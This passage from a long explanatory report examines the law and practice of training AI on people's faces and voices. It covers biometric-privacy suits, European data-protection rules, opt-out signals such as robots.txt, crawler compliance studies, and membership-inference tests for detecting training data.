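Showing that any of these people's voices went into a model is difficult. The plaintiffs allege it "on information and belief," meaning they believe it but cannot show it from their own knowledge. Nvidia says it trained one version of Magpie on about 70,000 hours of speech but has not published a full list of sources. The plaintiffs therefore argue from circumstances. Rogers's four decades of broadcasts are long, clear recordings of one speaker, which is what a developer would want. Nvidia has also released Granary, a collection of about a million hours of speech drawn partly from YouTube, and Rogers has an interview on YouTube.

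This makes it plausible that Nvidia used some of the plaintiffs' recordings, but the evidence is indirect. Nvidia used Granary for Canary and Parakeet, which transcribe speech and do not clone voices. An interview on YouTube is also not necessarily in Granary. The complaint also cites a 404 Media report that Nvidia was processing "a human lifetime" of video every day, but that project was for a video dataset.

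The plaintiffs rely more heavily on Nvidia's own rules. The company tells customers to clone only speakers who have consented, and it limited its conversational model PersonaPlex to 18 ready-made voices. The plaintiffs argue that Nvidia understood the need for consent and ignored it for training. The comparison is fair ethically, but it proves less about the law because those rules concern imitating a chosen speaker from a reference input.

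Google and Meta asked the judges in late July to dismiss the cases against them. Both say the complaints contain no facts showing that they used these plaintiffs' recordings. According to Shopifreaks' *Google and Meta move to dismiss voice actors' AI training suits* (2026), Google also says that it trains on licensed YouTube content, and that nothing suggests it extracts voiceprints or produces a voice the public would recognize as a plaintiff's. Google's argument about voiceprints is stronger than its argument about licenses, because BIPA requires a release from the speaker, and a license from YouTube or an uploader would not meet that requirement.

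The judges must decide how specifically plaintiffs have to identify the recordings a company used. Requiring them to name the exact file would let a developer avoid these suits by keeping its training data secret, but if owning a podcast is enough, any podcast owner could sue every speech company and demand its internal records. A sensible compromise would be to require less detail when a company has disclosed less, provided that the plaintiff's recordings closely match what the company is known to collect. News coverage had reported no ruling on either motion by early December 2026.

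Facebook and Instagram users accuse Meta of using their facial data to train AI models. Meta replied in November that they can't show it used their specific photos, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. Meta also says BIPA does not apply to it, because the law exempts certain financial institutions and Meta has a financial-services subsidiary. If this argument succeeded, a technology company could avoid the law by owning a payments business.

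### Two voiceprint cases with opposite results

Meta has lost a ruling in an older case and won another case that looks similar. Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, dictated messages and made calls through Messenger. She says Meta turned her speech into a voiceprint without the required notice and release. Meta says it collected only recordings.

Meta first argued that California law should apply instead of BIPA. Judge Susan Illston rejected this in 2024 because, as Courthouse News quoted her, Illinois would otherwise "suffer a complete negation" of its protections. In May 2026 she also denied Meta summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, she held that it did not matter whether Meta had used Delgado's voice data to identify her, since "BIPA applies if it could." Delgado had evidence that a jury could reasonably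 believe showed Meta could connect recordings to accounts. Illston did not say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

Meta asked to have an appeals court settle that question immediately. It argued that a recording should not count merely because a company could convert it into another kind of data and combine that with other information. The argument has some merit, since almost any large technology company could make a voiceprint from almost any recording. Illston refused the request in July, saying that *Zellmer* had already set the standard, according to MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026).

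In September, a California judge dismissed a suit by a man who accused Meta of capturing his voiceprint through Messenger. He had sued under an anti-hacking law rather than BIPA (MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026)). Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge found he had consented to this kind of use when he joined.

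The two cases may involve identical technology, but their results differ because an anti-hacking claim generally fails if the user gave permission, which broad account terms can provide. BIPA requires notice about the biometric data itself and a written release for it. A Californian who accepted Meta's terms may therefore have no claim where an Illinois user of the same app does. Neither ruling would decide the journalists' cases. Delgado spoke directly into Meta's products, so she can easily show that the company received her voice. Rogers says he never had an Nvidia account or accepted its terms for voice products, so a defense based on sign-up terms would not work against him.

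### What the damages could come to

BIPA's fixed damages explain why companies fight so hard over definitions. In the Alexa case, the judge wrote that a class could include nearly 1.2 million people in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014, according to Legal Newsline. Damages for a class that size would total almost $1.2 billion at $1,000 per person, or almost $6 billion at $5,000.

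In January 2026, an Illinois state judge certified an even larger class against Apple, for users of its voice assistant, Siri. Siri had about 2.6 to 3.9 million users in the state, according to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*. Damages would be $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion at the lower rate of $1,000 per person, and $13 billion to $19.5 billion at the higher rate of $5,000.

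These figures assume one award per person. They could once have been far higher, because the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a company violates BIPA every time it scans someone. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it might owe its 9,500 workers more than $17 billion. Legislators amended the law in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method, that person can now recover only once for the collection. This limit applies to someone who has spoken to Alexa ten thousand times, and it would also apply to a broadcaster with thousands of recordings in a training set.

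Damages in the voice suits could still be large under the amendment. The Nvidia plaintiffs read the amendment, together with an April 2026 appeals decision in *Clay v. Union Pacific*, as allowing a separate award for each section that a company violates. They allege violations of all five sections, which would mean $5,000 to $25,000 per person, or $500 million to $2.5 billion for a class of 100,000 Illinois speakers.

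Payments have usually been lower. Facebook settled a BIPA case over face recognition for $650 million in 2020. Whole Foods paid $300,000 to settle a claim by 330 warehouse workers whose voiceprints it used to verify their identities, or about $909 each before fees. Critics reasonably complain that the fixed sums bear little relation to anyone's losses. But a person whose voice a developer used in training would struggle to prove any loss, and without a fixed sum hardly anybody would sue.

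### Other states and "publicly available" data

Most American privacy laws restrict developers less because they exempt information that is already public. The exemptions differ, which can affect whether they cover a photograph posted by someone other than the person pictured.

| State | Treatment of public material | Consequence for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No general exemption | A public recording can still yield a protected voiceprint |
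| California | Exempts much public information, but not biometric information collected without the person's knowledge | A developer can often use the picture, but a secret face scan is different |
| Virginia | Exempts public information, and does not treat photographs, recordings or data generated from them as biometric data | Most training on scraped faces and voices falls outside the law |
| Texas | Since January 2026, a public picture does not imply consent to a face scan unless the person shown made it public | A separate exemption covers AI training unless the system is used to identify particular people |

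California's exemption also covers information that a person disclosed to someone else without restricting it to a specific audience. A developer would say the exemption applies to footage of the cousin because she danced in front of a hired photographer and set no conditions, but she could answer that the wedding guests were a specific audience.

The Texas law distinguishes the person whose face or voice is in a file from the person who uploads it, but makes that distinction irrelevant for most generative models. Still, Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle claims under the state's biometric law, according to *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) by Loevy & Loevy, the firm that represents the journalists. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so residents cannot bring a case like Delgado's themselves.

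### Legal grounds for training in Europe

In the European Union, a developer needs a legal basis under the GDPR as soon as it collects a photo of someone's face or a recording of their voice. Consent is one of six legal bases, but developers that scrape the web usually rely on another, "legitimate interests," which has three conditions. The company must be pursuing a lawful interest, it must need the data to do so, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. In October 2024, the EU's highest court confirmed that a purely commercial interest can meet the first condition, contrary to the Dutch regulator's view.

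Most of the argument is therefore about need and balance. A developer has to explain why it couldn't get similar results with less personal data, such as blurred faces or paid recordings. The balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Using a politician's speech is easier to justify than using a toast at a private party, and children's interests count for more than adults'. The developer must normally tell people that it has their data, but it can publish a general notice if contacting each of them would take disproportionate effort.

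Someone whose data a company uses on this basis has a right to object for reasons relating to her own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests. The company bears the burden of proof, but only after she has learned about the use and objected.

The GDPR sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include data about health and religion and biometric data used to identify someone. Companies may not process these data unless a specific exception applies, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the information public herself. A photograph counts as biometric data only when software processes the face in a way that allows unique identification, and the stricter rules apply if identification is the purpose.

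An image generator trained on pictures of the dance floor would normally fall outside those biometric rules. A cloning service is harder to classify because its embedding may be precise enough to identify the speaker, even though the service uses it to imitate him. The embedding might therefore count as a voiceprint in Illinois, where Illston asked what the data could do, but fall outside Europe's special rules, which depend on why it is used. Photographs can also be sensitive for other reasons. The surgeon's pictures of Lapine and the captioned photograph of a child in a hospital bed reveal health information, regardless of how anyone uses the faces.

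### Whether a model is itself personal data

If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR still applies to it after the developer deletes the pictures. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data as such. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, took a more cautious position that December in its Opinion 28/2024.

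The European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must judge each case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about a person from it or obtain such data by querying it. Regulators must consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use. As an example of a model that cannot be anonymous, the Board gave one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice.

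ReadSpeaker's Iona, made from Gayanne Potter's recordings, looks much like that example. Stable Diffusion 1.4 would also be hard to treat as free of personal data, at least for Ann Graham Lotz, since her name alone produced a near-copy of her portrait. If nobody can get the cousin's picture out of the model, however, the model may hold no personal data about her, even though a developer needed a legal basis to train on the picture.

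The Board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests for training if they meet all three conditions. Safeguards can help, such as excluding certain websites or letting people object before training begins. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, order it to erase part of the dataset or, if milder measures would not work, order it to delete the whole model. Another company that later uses the model is expected to check how the developer trained it. But if the developer makes the model truly anonymous, later uses may still be lawful despite the original violation. This is reasonable for the later user, but a developer could collect data unlawfully and keep much of the benefit.

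### Meta's training plans and the Cologne ruling

Meta relied on the legitimate-interests argument for its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts in 2024. It paused the plan at the request of its Irish regulator, then set a new start date of May 27, 2025. A consumer organization in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to block the training.

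The court refused on May 23. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would be as effective. It gave weight to Meta's safeguards: the company would use only public posts from adults, had announced its plan in advance, offered ways to object, and would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Removing those identifiers does little to protect people in photographs, because their faces remain.

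The judges also considered sensitive information about people who were not the account holder and had not made it public themselves. They drew on earlier cases about search engines and held that, in this setting, the prohibition on using such data applies only once the person concerned asks for its removal. A friend who appears in somebody else's selfie must therefore request a protection she should have automatically. The approach is practical, since Meta could not check every post for hints about a stranger's health, but it is less convincing as a reading of a rule that starts with a prohibition.

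The court ruled in a quick preliminary procedure, so it made only a summary assessment and did not hear full evidence about the training. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere in Europe, and it offers little guidance on developers that scrape other companies' websites, where the people pictured receive no announcement and have no account through which to object.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to make AI training easier. Its Digital Omnibus package would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI, though they would still have to weigh people's interests and offer an unconditional right to object. The package would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training sets if the developer had tried to keep it out and removed what it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to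 keep the data out of the model's output. The package would also narrow the definition of personal data, a change that the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data-protection supervisor urged legislators to reject in February 2026. The package will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

The unconditional right to object would improve on current law for a person who knows about the training. The proposal would probably make things worse for the cousin, because it strengthens the developer's position and leaves her to find out about the training herself.

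Amnesty International takes a much harder line than the regulators, claiming in May 2026 that generative AI's use of people's data is illegal "by design." That is too broad as a description of current European law, because both the Board and the Cologne court accept that some training without consent can be legal. For the regulators, whether training is lawful depends on what a company collects, why it needs it and which safeguards it applies. Amnesty's claim does fit some practices well. A developer that downloads everything it can find, including data about children and patients, and tells no one would struggle to satisfy the Board's conditions. But ScotRail's voice, made from recordings of an employee who knew where it would be used, shows that a developer can build a generative system with permission.

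### Clearview AI and the limits of enforcement

The most determined campaign against scraping faces has targeted Clearview AI, an American company that sells face recognition to the police. It has collected billions of photographs from the web and computed an embedding of each face so that customers can search for a person by picture. Clearview is a much easier case than an image generator because its product's whole purpose is to identify people.

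European regulators agreed that Clearview's collection of faces was illegal. Italy, Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million when it did not comply. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. The regulators also ordered Clearview to stop collecting the faces of people in their countries or to delete those it already had.

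Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the rules did not apply to it. The GDPR does cover foreign companies that monitor people's behavior in Europe, but a regulator can't easily collect money from a company with no assets there. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in October 2025, arguing that Clearview was ignoring the fines. The Dutch regulator has considered holding Clearview's directors personally liable, which might work better because authorities could act against them when they travel to Europe.

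Britain fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal canceled the fine in 2023, ruling that Britain lacked the power to impose it because Clearview's clients were foreign law-enforcement bodies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that British law did apply and sent the case back.

BIPA achieved more in some respects, because Clearview could not avoid American courts. The company argued that searching public photographs was protected free speech, but an Illinois judge let the American Civil Liberties Union's suit proceed in 2021. In the settlement the following year, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States. A separate class action ended in March 2025 with a settlement that gave the people pictured a 23% stake in Clearview, then worth about $52 million, because the company could not afford to pay cash. The value of their compensation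 therefore depends on how well Clearview does.

Regulators have more influence over a developer with a European business to protect. Meta, whose European headquarters are in Dublin, delayed its AI training for nearly a year at the Irish regulator's request, although it had not been fined.

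## How opt-outs work and how many images they reach

European law gives people a right to object to training, but an objection achieves little unless it reaches the company that holds the picture, identifies the right file and arrives before training starts. The available opt-outs differ on all of these points. Most identify material by website, link or account, and only a registry of faces or voices identifies it by the person who appears in it.

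| Mechanism | Who can use it | What it identifies | When it takes effect | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | Whoever runs the server | A site or part of one, and named crawlers | At the crawler's next visit | Crawlers whose operators choose to; in the EU it may also reserve copyright |
| Page and image tags | Whoever controls the page or server | One page or image | At the next download | Anyone whose software checks for the tag |
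| Removal lists | Anyone who finds the link | A link or file | When a developer next checks the list | Developers who use the list |
| Objection forms | Usually the account holder | An account, or material the person points out | Before the next round of training | The company that offers the form |
| Face or voice registries | The person depicted | The person, through an embedding | When a company next compares its files with the registry | Companies that take part |

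### Signals on websites

Engineers devised robots.txt in 1994, mainly to keep crawlers from overloading servers. It is a text file, kept at a fixed address on a website, that lists which crawlers may visit which parts. If the wedding studio doesn't want OpenAI to train on its pictures, it can name GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and disallow the whole site. That rule applies only to GPTBot, so the studio has to list Common Crawl's CCBot and every other company's crawler separately. As *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) points out, it can't list a crawler it has never heard of. The studio could disallow all crawlers instead, but that would also keep search engines away.

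Each file covers only the server it sits on. The studio can block CCBot to stop Common Crawl from copying its pages, which keeps new links to its pictures out of datasets like CommonPool. But the pictures may be on a delivery company's server, where the studio's file doesn't apply, and anyone who already has a link to one can fetch it there.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the technical standard's warning that robots.txt rules "are not a form of access authorization." The file can still have legal effect in Europe. EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightholder has reserved that use by "machine-readable means," and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect such reservations. Courts have not settled what counts as a valid reservation. *Who sets the consent signal?*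 (Lawenda, 2026) notes that a Budapest court accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine, while an Amsterdam court found a file that excluded only certain AI crawlers insufficient. Only the copyright holder can make this reservation, so the cousin cannot make one for a picture whose copyright belongs to the photographer.

Sites can also mark a single page or image. The art platform DeviantArt proposed a "noai" tag for this, but *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that only 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites used it.

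Many owners object through terms of service or watermarks, which people can read but software can't easily follow. Lee and colleagues examined the 50 web domains that supplied the most images to CommonPool's English-language subset. About 60% of those images came from sites whose terms of service prohibit scraping. They also estimate that 9% to 13% of the whole pool carries a watermark. The best of their four detection programs found only 59% of the watermarked images in a hand-labeled sample, and about half of the images it flagged had no watermark.

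### Removal lists and objection forms

A removal list applies to a dataset instead of a website. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, connects to a tool from the company Spawning that lets people search the dataset for their material and have it removed. Spawning also introduced ai.txt, a file for stating whether AI developers may use a site's pictures. According to Liu and colleagues, software reads ai.txt when it downloads a picture for training, not when a crawler first finds the page. This timing helps because an objection made today can apply to a link collected years ago. But the file works only if the developer checks it, and Liu and colleagues couldn't tell how its enforcement would differ from that of robots.txt.

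The cousin would first have to find the picture in the dataset, along with any copies at other web addresses. An opt-out list could identify files by their hashes, but an ordinary hash changes if somebody resizes the picture. Software that recognizes near-copies would still match the resized picture, but it wouldn't find other photographs of her.

Objection forms on social platforms are easier to use because the company already knows which posts belong to the account. They do little for someone who appears in other people's posts unless the company has another way to find that person. A form submitted after training may also come too late to change the model.

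### How a new objection misses an old copy

CommonPool shows how much the timing of an opt-out matters. Suppose the studio posted the dance-floor picture in 2019 and Common Crawl copied the page that year. CommonPool's curators took the link from the archive and downloaded the picture, along with the rest of the pool, by March 2023. In 2024 the studio blocks all AI crawlers in its robots.txt. In 2025 a developer runs CommonPool's download script and still gets the picture, because the script doesn't check robots.txt.

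Hong and colleagues report that Common Crawl respects robots.txt, but CommonPool uses its crawls from 2014 to 2022, when many sites had not yet written rules about AI. In 2019, the studio consented, at most, to the use of its images by a web archive and search engines.

The script checks for a tag that a server can send with each image. In the auditors' April 2025 download, this tag blocked about 51,000 of the 12.8 million images, or 0.4%. A site has to attach the tag to every picture, and anyone running the script can switch the check off. Neither the tag nor deleting the picture affects copies that people downloaded in 2023.

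Copies on several sites make an objection weaker still. Suppose the picture is on five websites, and each independently blocks its collection with probability 0.8. The chance that all five do so is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

A crawler would therefore get at least one copy about 67% of the time. Keeping all five copies out 80% of the time would require each site to block collection about 95.6% of the time.

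Treating the sites' decisions as independent is a simplification. If all five sites used the same hosting company and its default determined whether they blocked, either all or none would block, and the chance that all five did would be 80% again. But 80% is a very generous assumption, since Lawenda found an AI opt-out on 4.3% of the reachable sites in a random sample of Slovak domains. At that rate, and with independent decisions, all five sites would opt out in about one in seven million cases.

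### Whether crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues put robots.txt rules on websites they controlled and watched which crawlers followed them. OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot and a Meta crawler followed the rules, but Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. The test is no longer recent, and it couldn't assess many of the other crawlers on their list because those crawlers never visited the sites.

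Some opt-outs can't be tested this way. A site lists the name Google-Extended to tell Google not to use its pages for certain AI purposes. No crawler uses that name, and Google's ordinary search crawler keeps collecting the pages, so the site's server records look the same whether or not Google honors the request.

Newer figures are worse, but they mostly concern bots that load a page because a user has just asked a chatbot about something. TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells content licensing, found that about 15% of these AI page fetchers reached addresses that European sites had disallowed in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). ChatGPT's fetcher reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that named it. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to these requests because a person started them, whereas Anthropic says that all three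 of its bots respect the file. The figures therefore partly reflect a disagreement about what robots.txt covers, and they are poor evidence that training crawlers ignore it. Mehri and colleagues cite a controlled study in which compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the instructions became stricter.

Network companies can block a crawler whether or not its operator cooperates. Since September 15, 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, has by default blocked training crawlers for new customers on pages that display advertisements. Blocking is a much stronger protection than a text file. The default would not cover the dance-floor picture, though, because a studio's page about its own work probably carries no advertising.

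Site owners also have reasons to let crawlers in. Research by Rutgers and Wharton, cited by PPC Land, found that news publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt. *terms.txt* (2026) adds that some bots collect material for both search and training, so refusing one use can mean losing the other. The photographer wants customers to find her. If she blocked crawlers, she would lose business, and the benefit would go to her guests.

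### How many websites object, and who decides

The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI datasets, conducted the first large study of these restrictions. The group examined websites behind three major text collections between April 2023 and April 2024. According to the summary in *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers went from almost none to more than 5% of the text in that year, and to more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. The group also found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

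That study is now dated, and it measured text, not photographs. In October 2026, a far larger study by Lawenda checked 3.4 million reachable websites in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary for opt-out signals. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These rates are probably too low, because the lists of sites came from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that block it. In Slovakia, where a random sample was possible, it gave a rate of 4.30%, compared with 2.94% from the Common Crawl list.

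Mehri and colleagues similarly found that, of 569 websites of American-backed startups, 3.2% blocked at least one AI training crawler and 82.1% named no AI crawler. Startups want publicity, so one would expect few of them to object. The researchers also run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI search.

Lawenda also worked out who had set each signal by comparing the files with templates from hosting and shop platforms. One company, Shoptet, produced 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Its shop software disallows AI training by default, and the opt-out line appeared in sampled shops within a few weeks in August and September 2026. Without Shoptet's opt-outs, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

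| Setting | Share of the company's sites that opt out |
|---|---|
| IdoSell, on by default | 95% |
| Shoptet, on by default | 60% to 67% in its three main markets |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, off by default | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace, off by default | 0.2% |

This is the best available evidence on how many people use an opt-out when they are offered one, and it shows that hardly any do. It covers only site owners, who can opt out on a settings page. People who appear on the sites have no such page and presumably object even less often, but developers have published little about how many people use their opt-out forms.

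Low use of opt-outs does not mean that people agree to training. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, although most did not trust AI companies to comply. Many artists on hosted websites also can't edit the file themselves. A Shoptet shop's refusal also shows little about what its owner wants. Lawenda calls such signals "delegated consent," and it is still unclear whether European law treats them as the rightholder's own decision.

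### The IETF's preference standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has made slow progress toward a common way to state these preferences. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) describes the working group that November as "back to square one" after an earlier draft failed to win agreement. The group set a new target of August 2026, but in IETF slides from the same meeting its chairs called the chances of reaching it "currently unforeseeable." By March 2026, the group had dropped many of the disputed terms, according to IETF minutes.

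The August 19, 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines only two uses, AI training and search. A preference statement can allow or disallow each use, and any use it leaves out counts as unknown. A site that wants to appear in search results but not in training sets would write "train-ai=n, search=y." If several statements about one file conflict, the most restrictive applies. The draft carries a notice that the group has not reached consensus on it.

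The definition of training covers only the use of a file to change the parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. It would seem to exclude training a face-recognition system like Clearview's, which doesn't generate synthetic content, and using the cousin's photograph as reference input, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

The draft leaves some room for the person depicted, because several parties may state preferences about the same file without having to own it. If the cousin could attach a refusal to the photograph, it would override the photographer's permission, but she has no obvious way to do so. A preference in robots.txt comes from the server, and Keller and Thomson warn that a recipient may be unable to tell whose wishes it represents. The group's charter, on the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, also puts enforcement, auditing and registries of preferences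 out of scope.

### Registries that look for a person

With a registry of faces, the cousin would not have to find each picture herself. She would submit a photograph, and the registry would compute an embedding from it. A developer would then compute embeddings for all the faces in its training set, compare them with the registry, and drop the pictures that matched. This could catch the studio's photograph, any copy on a wedding blog, and the friend's selfie, even if she didn't know those pictures existed.

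Using face matching to honor a few opt-outs would also require the developer to analyze the faces of millions of people who never enrolled, which it doesn't otherwise need to do to train an image generator. In Illinois, that could mean collecting face geometry without a written release. In Europe, stricter rules for biometric data would apply because the comparison would be meant to identify people.

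False matches become more common as the registry grows. Suppose 100,000 people have enrolled, the training set contains a billion other faces, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Each face is compared with all 100,000 entries and has about a 10% chance of at least one false match, so the developer would discard roughly 95 million faces by mistake. That may be tolerable for training, where each false match removes one picture out of very many. It would be much more serious if the same registry were used to decide whose photographs a user could edit.

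YouTube's likeness detection is the best-known working system of this kind. In October 2025, YouTube opened it to members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. To enroll, a creator agrees to the processing and supplies a government identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube then searches uploaded videos for that face and shows the creator possible matches, some of which are the creator's own genuine clips. The creator can ask for a video's removal, and YouTube decides whether the video breaks its rules.

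The system handles consent sensibly, because it searches only for the faces of people who want the search and supply a face for it. YouTube also controls the whole collection of videos, whereas no registry controls the whole web. But the system finds outputs, so a match shows that a face resembling the creator's appears in a video, not whether any model trained on the creator's footage. The video's maker may have used a single photograph as reference input. Removing the video also doesn't affect the model that produced it.

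OpenAI took the opposite approach to likeness in its Sora video app, launched in September 2025, which let people record their face and voice and choose which other users could put them in generated videos. This was closer to a permission registry, since nobody was meant to appear without enrolling. Like YouTube's system, it worked only within one company's product and covered the videos people made, not the data used to train the model. No registry launched in 2025 or 2026 appears to require developers in general to leave a person's face or voice out of training.

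### Opt-out or opt-in

Developers favor opt-out mainly because it gives them far more images to train on. At most about 2% of site owners turn on Cloudflare's switch against training. If people turned on a switch permitting training at the same rate, fewer than five million out of 220 million pictures would be available. The comparison is rough, but it explains why companies care so much about the default setting.

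Developers also argue that opt-out gives them more representative data. A model trained only on volunteers might draw young, wealthy or English-speaking people well and everyone else badly. This concern is reasonable, but opt-outs distort the data too. Lawenda found that popular websites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others, and cites a study in which 60% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of misinformation sites. Developers who use opt-in can correct an imbalance by recruiting and paying people from underrepresented groups. Mozilla's Common Voice has recruited volunteers who speak neglected languages.

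The case for opt-in rests on how hard it is to opt out. A person has to find a picture she may not know exists, then object to each company that might have it, as Hong and colleagues point out about CommonPool's removal tool. The low opt-out figures for site owners suggest that even a much lighter burden is too heavy for most people. She also has to object before training, because a developer may have no practical way to remove her picture from a finished model. A picture wrongly left out can still be added to the next model, and this difference is a good reason to put the burden of asking on the developer.

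A middle option is to make people choose. Cloudflare asks new customers whether to block AI crawlers instead of setting a default for them. Anthropic required its existing users to make a similar choice in 2025. When developers fine-tune on one person's face or voice, they can ask that person directly, so requiring opt-in adds little work.

None of this works for bystanders, because nobody has a chance to ask them. For scraped pictures, a workable default would be to blur every face that nobody has cleared for use. Developers who need faces would then have to pay for pictures of people who agreed.

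## Testing whether a model was trained on a particular person

Consent rules and opt-outs are hard to enforce if outsiders can't tell whether a developer followed them. Developers often keep their training sets private, so the plaintiffs in the May 2026 voice suits had to rely on circumstantial evidence. An output that resembles someone doesn't prove that the model was trained on them, because the resemblance may come from a reference input or from chance. Researchers have therefore looked for traces of particular training data in how a finished model responds.

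### How a membership test works

Membership inference relies on a model's tendency to have slightly lower error on its training pictures than on similar pictures outside the training set.

Suppose the bride's cousin wants to know whether a developer trained on the studio's dance-floor picture. She first scores the model on that picture. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes one method, which is to damage the picture, have the model restore it, and measure how closely the result matches the original. She then scores similar pictures that she knows the developer did not have, and sets a threshold that few of them reach. If the dance-floor picture reaches it, the test is positive.

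A test's true-positive rate is the share of pictures used in training that test positive, and its false-positive rate is the share of unused pictures that do. A stricter threshold lowers both. Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, because average accuracy does not show whether a test can identify anyone with confidence. Most earlier tests did poorly by this standard.

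The strongest tests also involve training comparison models with and without the picture to see how the score changes. An outsider usually can't do this. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the more realistic situation, in which the tester has one finished model and can't train others.

### What a positive result is worth

Even with an accurate test, many positive results will be wrong if the developer used few of the photographs that people test. Suppose 10,000 people each test one photograph, and the developer used 1% of them. The test has a detection rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore flags 10 of the 100 used photographs and about 10 of the 9,900 unused ones. If a person's photograph tests positive, there is about a 50% chance that the developer used it.

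If the false-positive rate is 1%, about 99 unused photographs test positive and her chance falls to about 9%. In general,

$$P(\text{used}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{pT}{pT+(1-p)F},$$

where $p$ is the chance of use before the test, $T$ is the detection rate and $F$ is the false-positive rate.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting chance that the person was in the training data. Phil Rogers, one of the broadcasters suing Nvidia, has four decades of clear recordings, so 50% might be a reasonable starting chance for him. A positive result from even the weaker test would then raise it to about 91%. A negative result changes the chance very little in either case. For someone who started at 1%, it lowers the chance only to about 0.9%, so a developer couldn't cite the result as proof that she was left out of the training data.

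Small error rates are also hard to measure. If one of 1,000 unused photographs tests positive, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.5%. A rate that high would reduce the 50% in the first example to about 17%.

### One photograph or any photograph

The cousin may care more about whether the developer used any picture of her than about whether it used a particular one. *Identity-Focused Inference and Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) treats these as separate questions. Testing for a particular picture requires that exact picture, which she may never have seen, while testing for a person can use other pictures of her.

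She can't replace the second test by running the first on every photo in her album. If she tests 100 photos that weren't used in training, at a false-positive rate of 1% and with independent errors, the chance of at least one false positive is $1-0.99^{100}$, about 63%.

Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests they studied often wrongly flagged samples that weren't used in training but closely resembled one that was. In their example, an auditor presents test results to a judge, and the company discredits the results by showing how often the test fails on such samples. The cousin might not mind this error if the similar picture was another shot of her from the same evening, but it would matter if the picture showed a different guest in the same light.

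### Results on image, speech and audio models

The most practical tests need only a model's finished outputs. Bohacek and Farid (2025), in *GenAI Confessions*, fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100 photographs of city scenes and left out 100 similar ones that they had taken over the same two days. They gave the model each photograph as a starting point and let it make changes of varying size. The outputs stayed closer to the starting photograph when it came from the training set, and the test detected 74% of the training photographs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

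That is a high rate, but each round of testing included only about 40 unused pictures, too few to measure a 1% error rate well. The 100 photographs were also the entire fine-tuning set, so each had far more influence than one wedding picture among 220 million. Bohacek and Farid reached a higher detection rate, 90%, on 74 web images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to have memorized. But their unused pictures came from another image generator, so the test may partly have separated ordinary web images from artificial ones.

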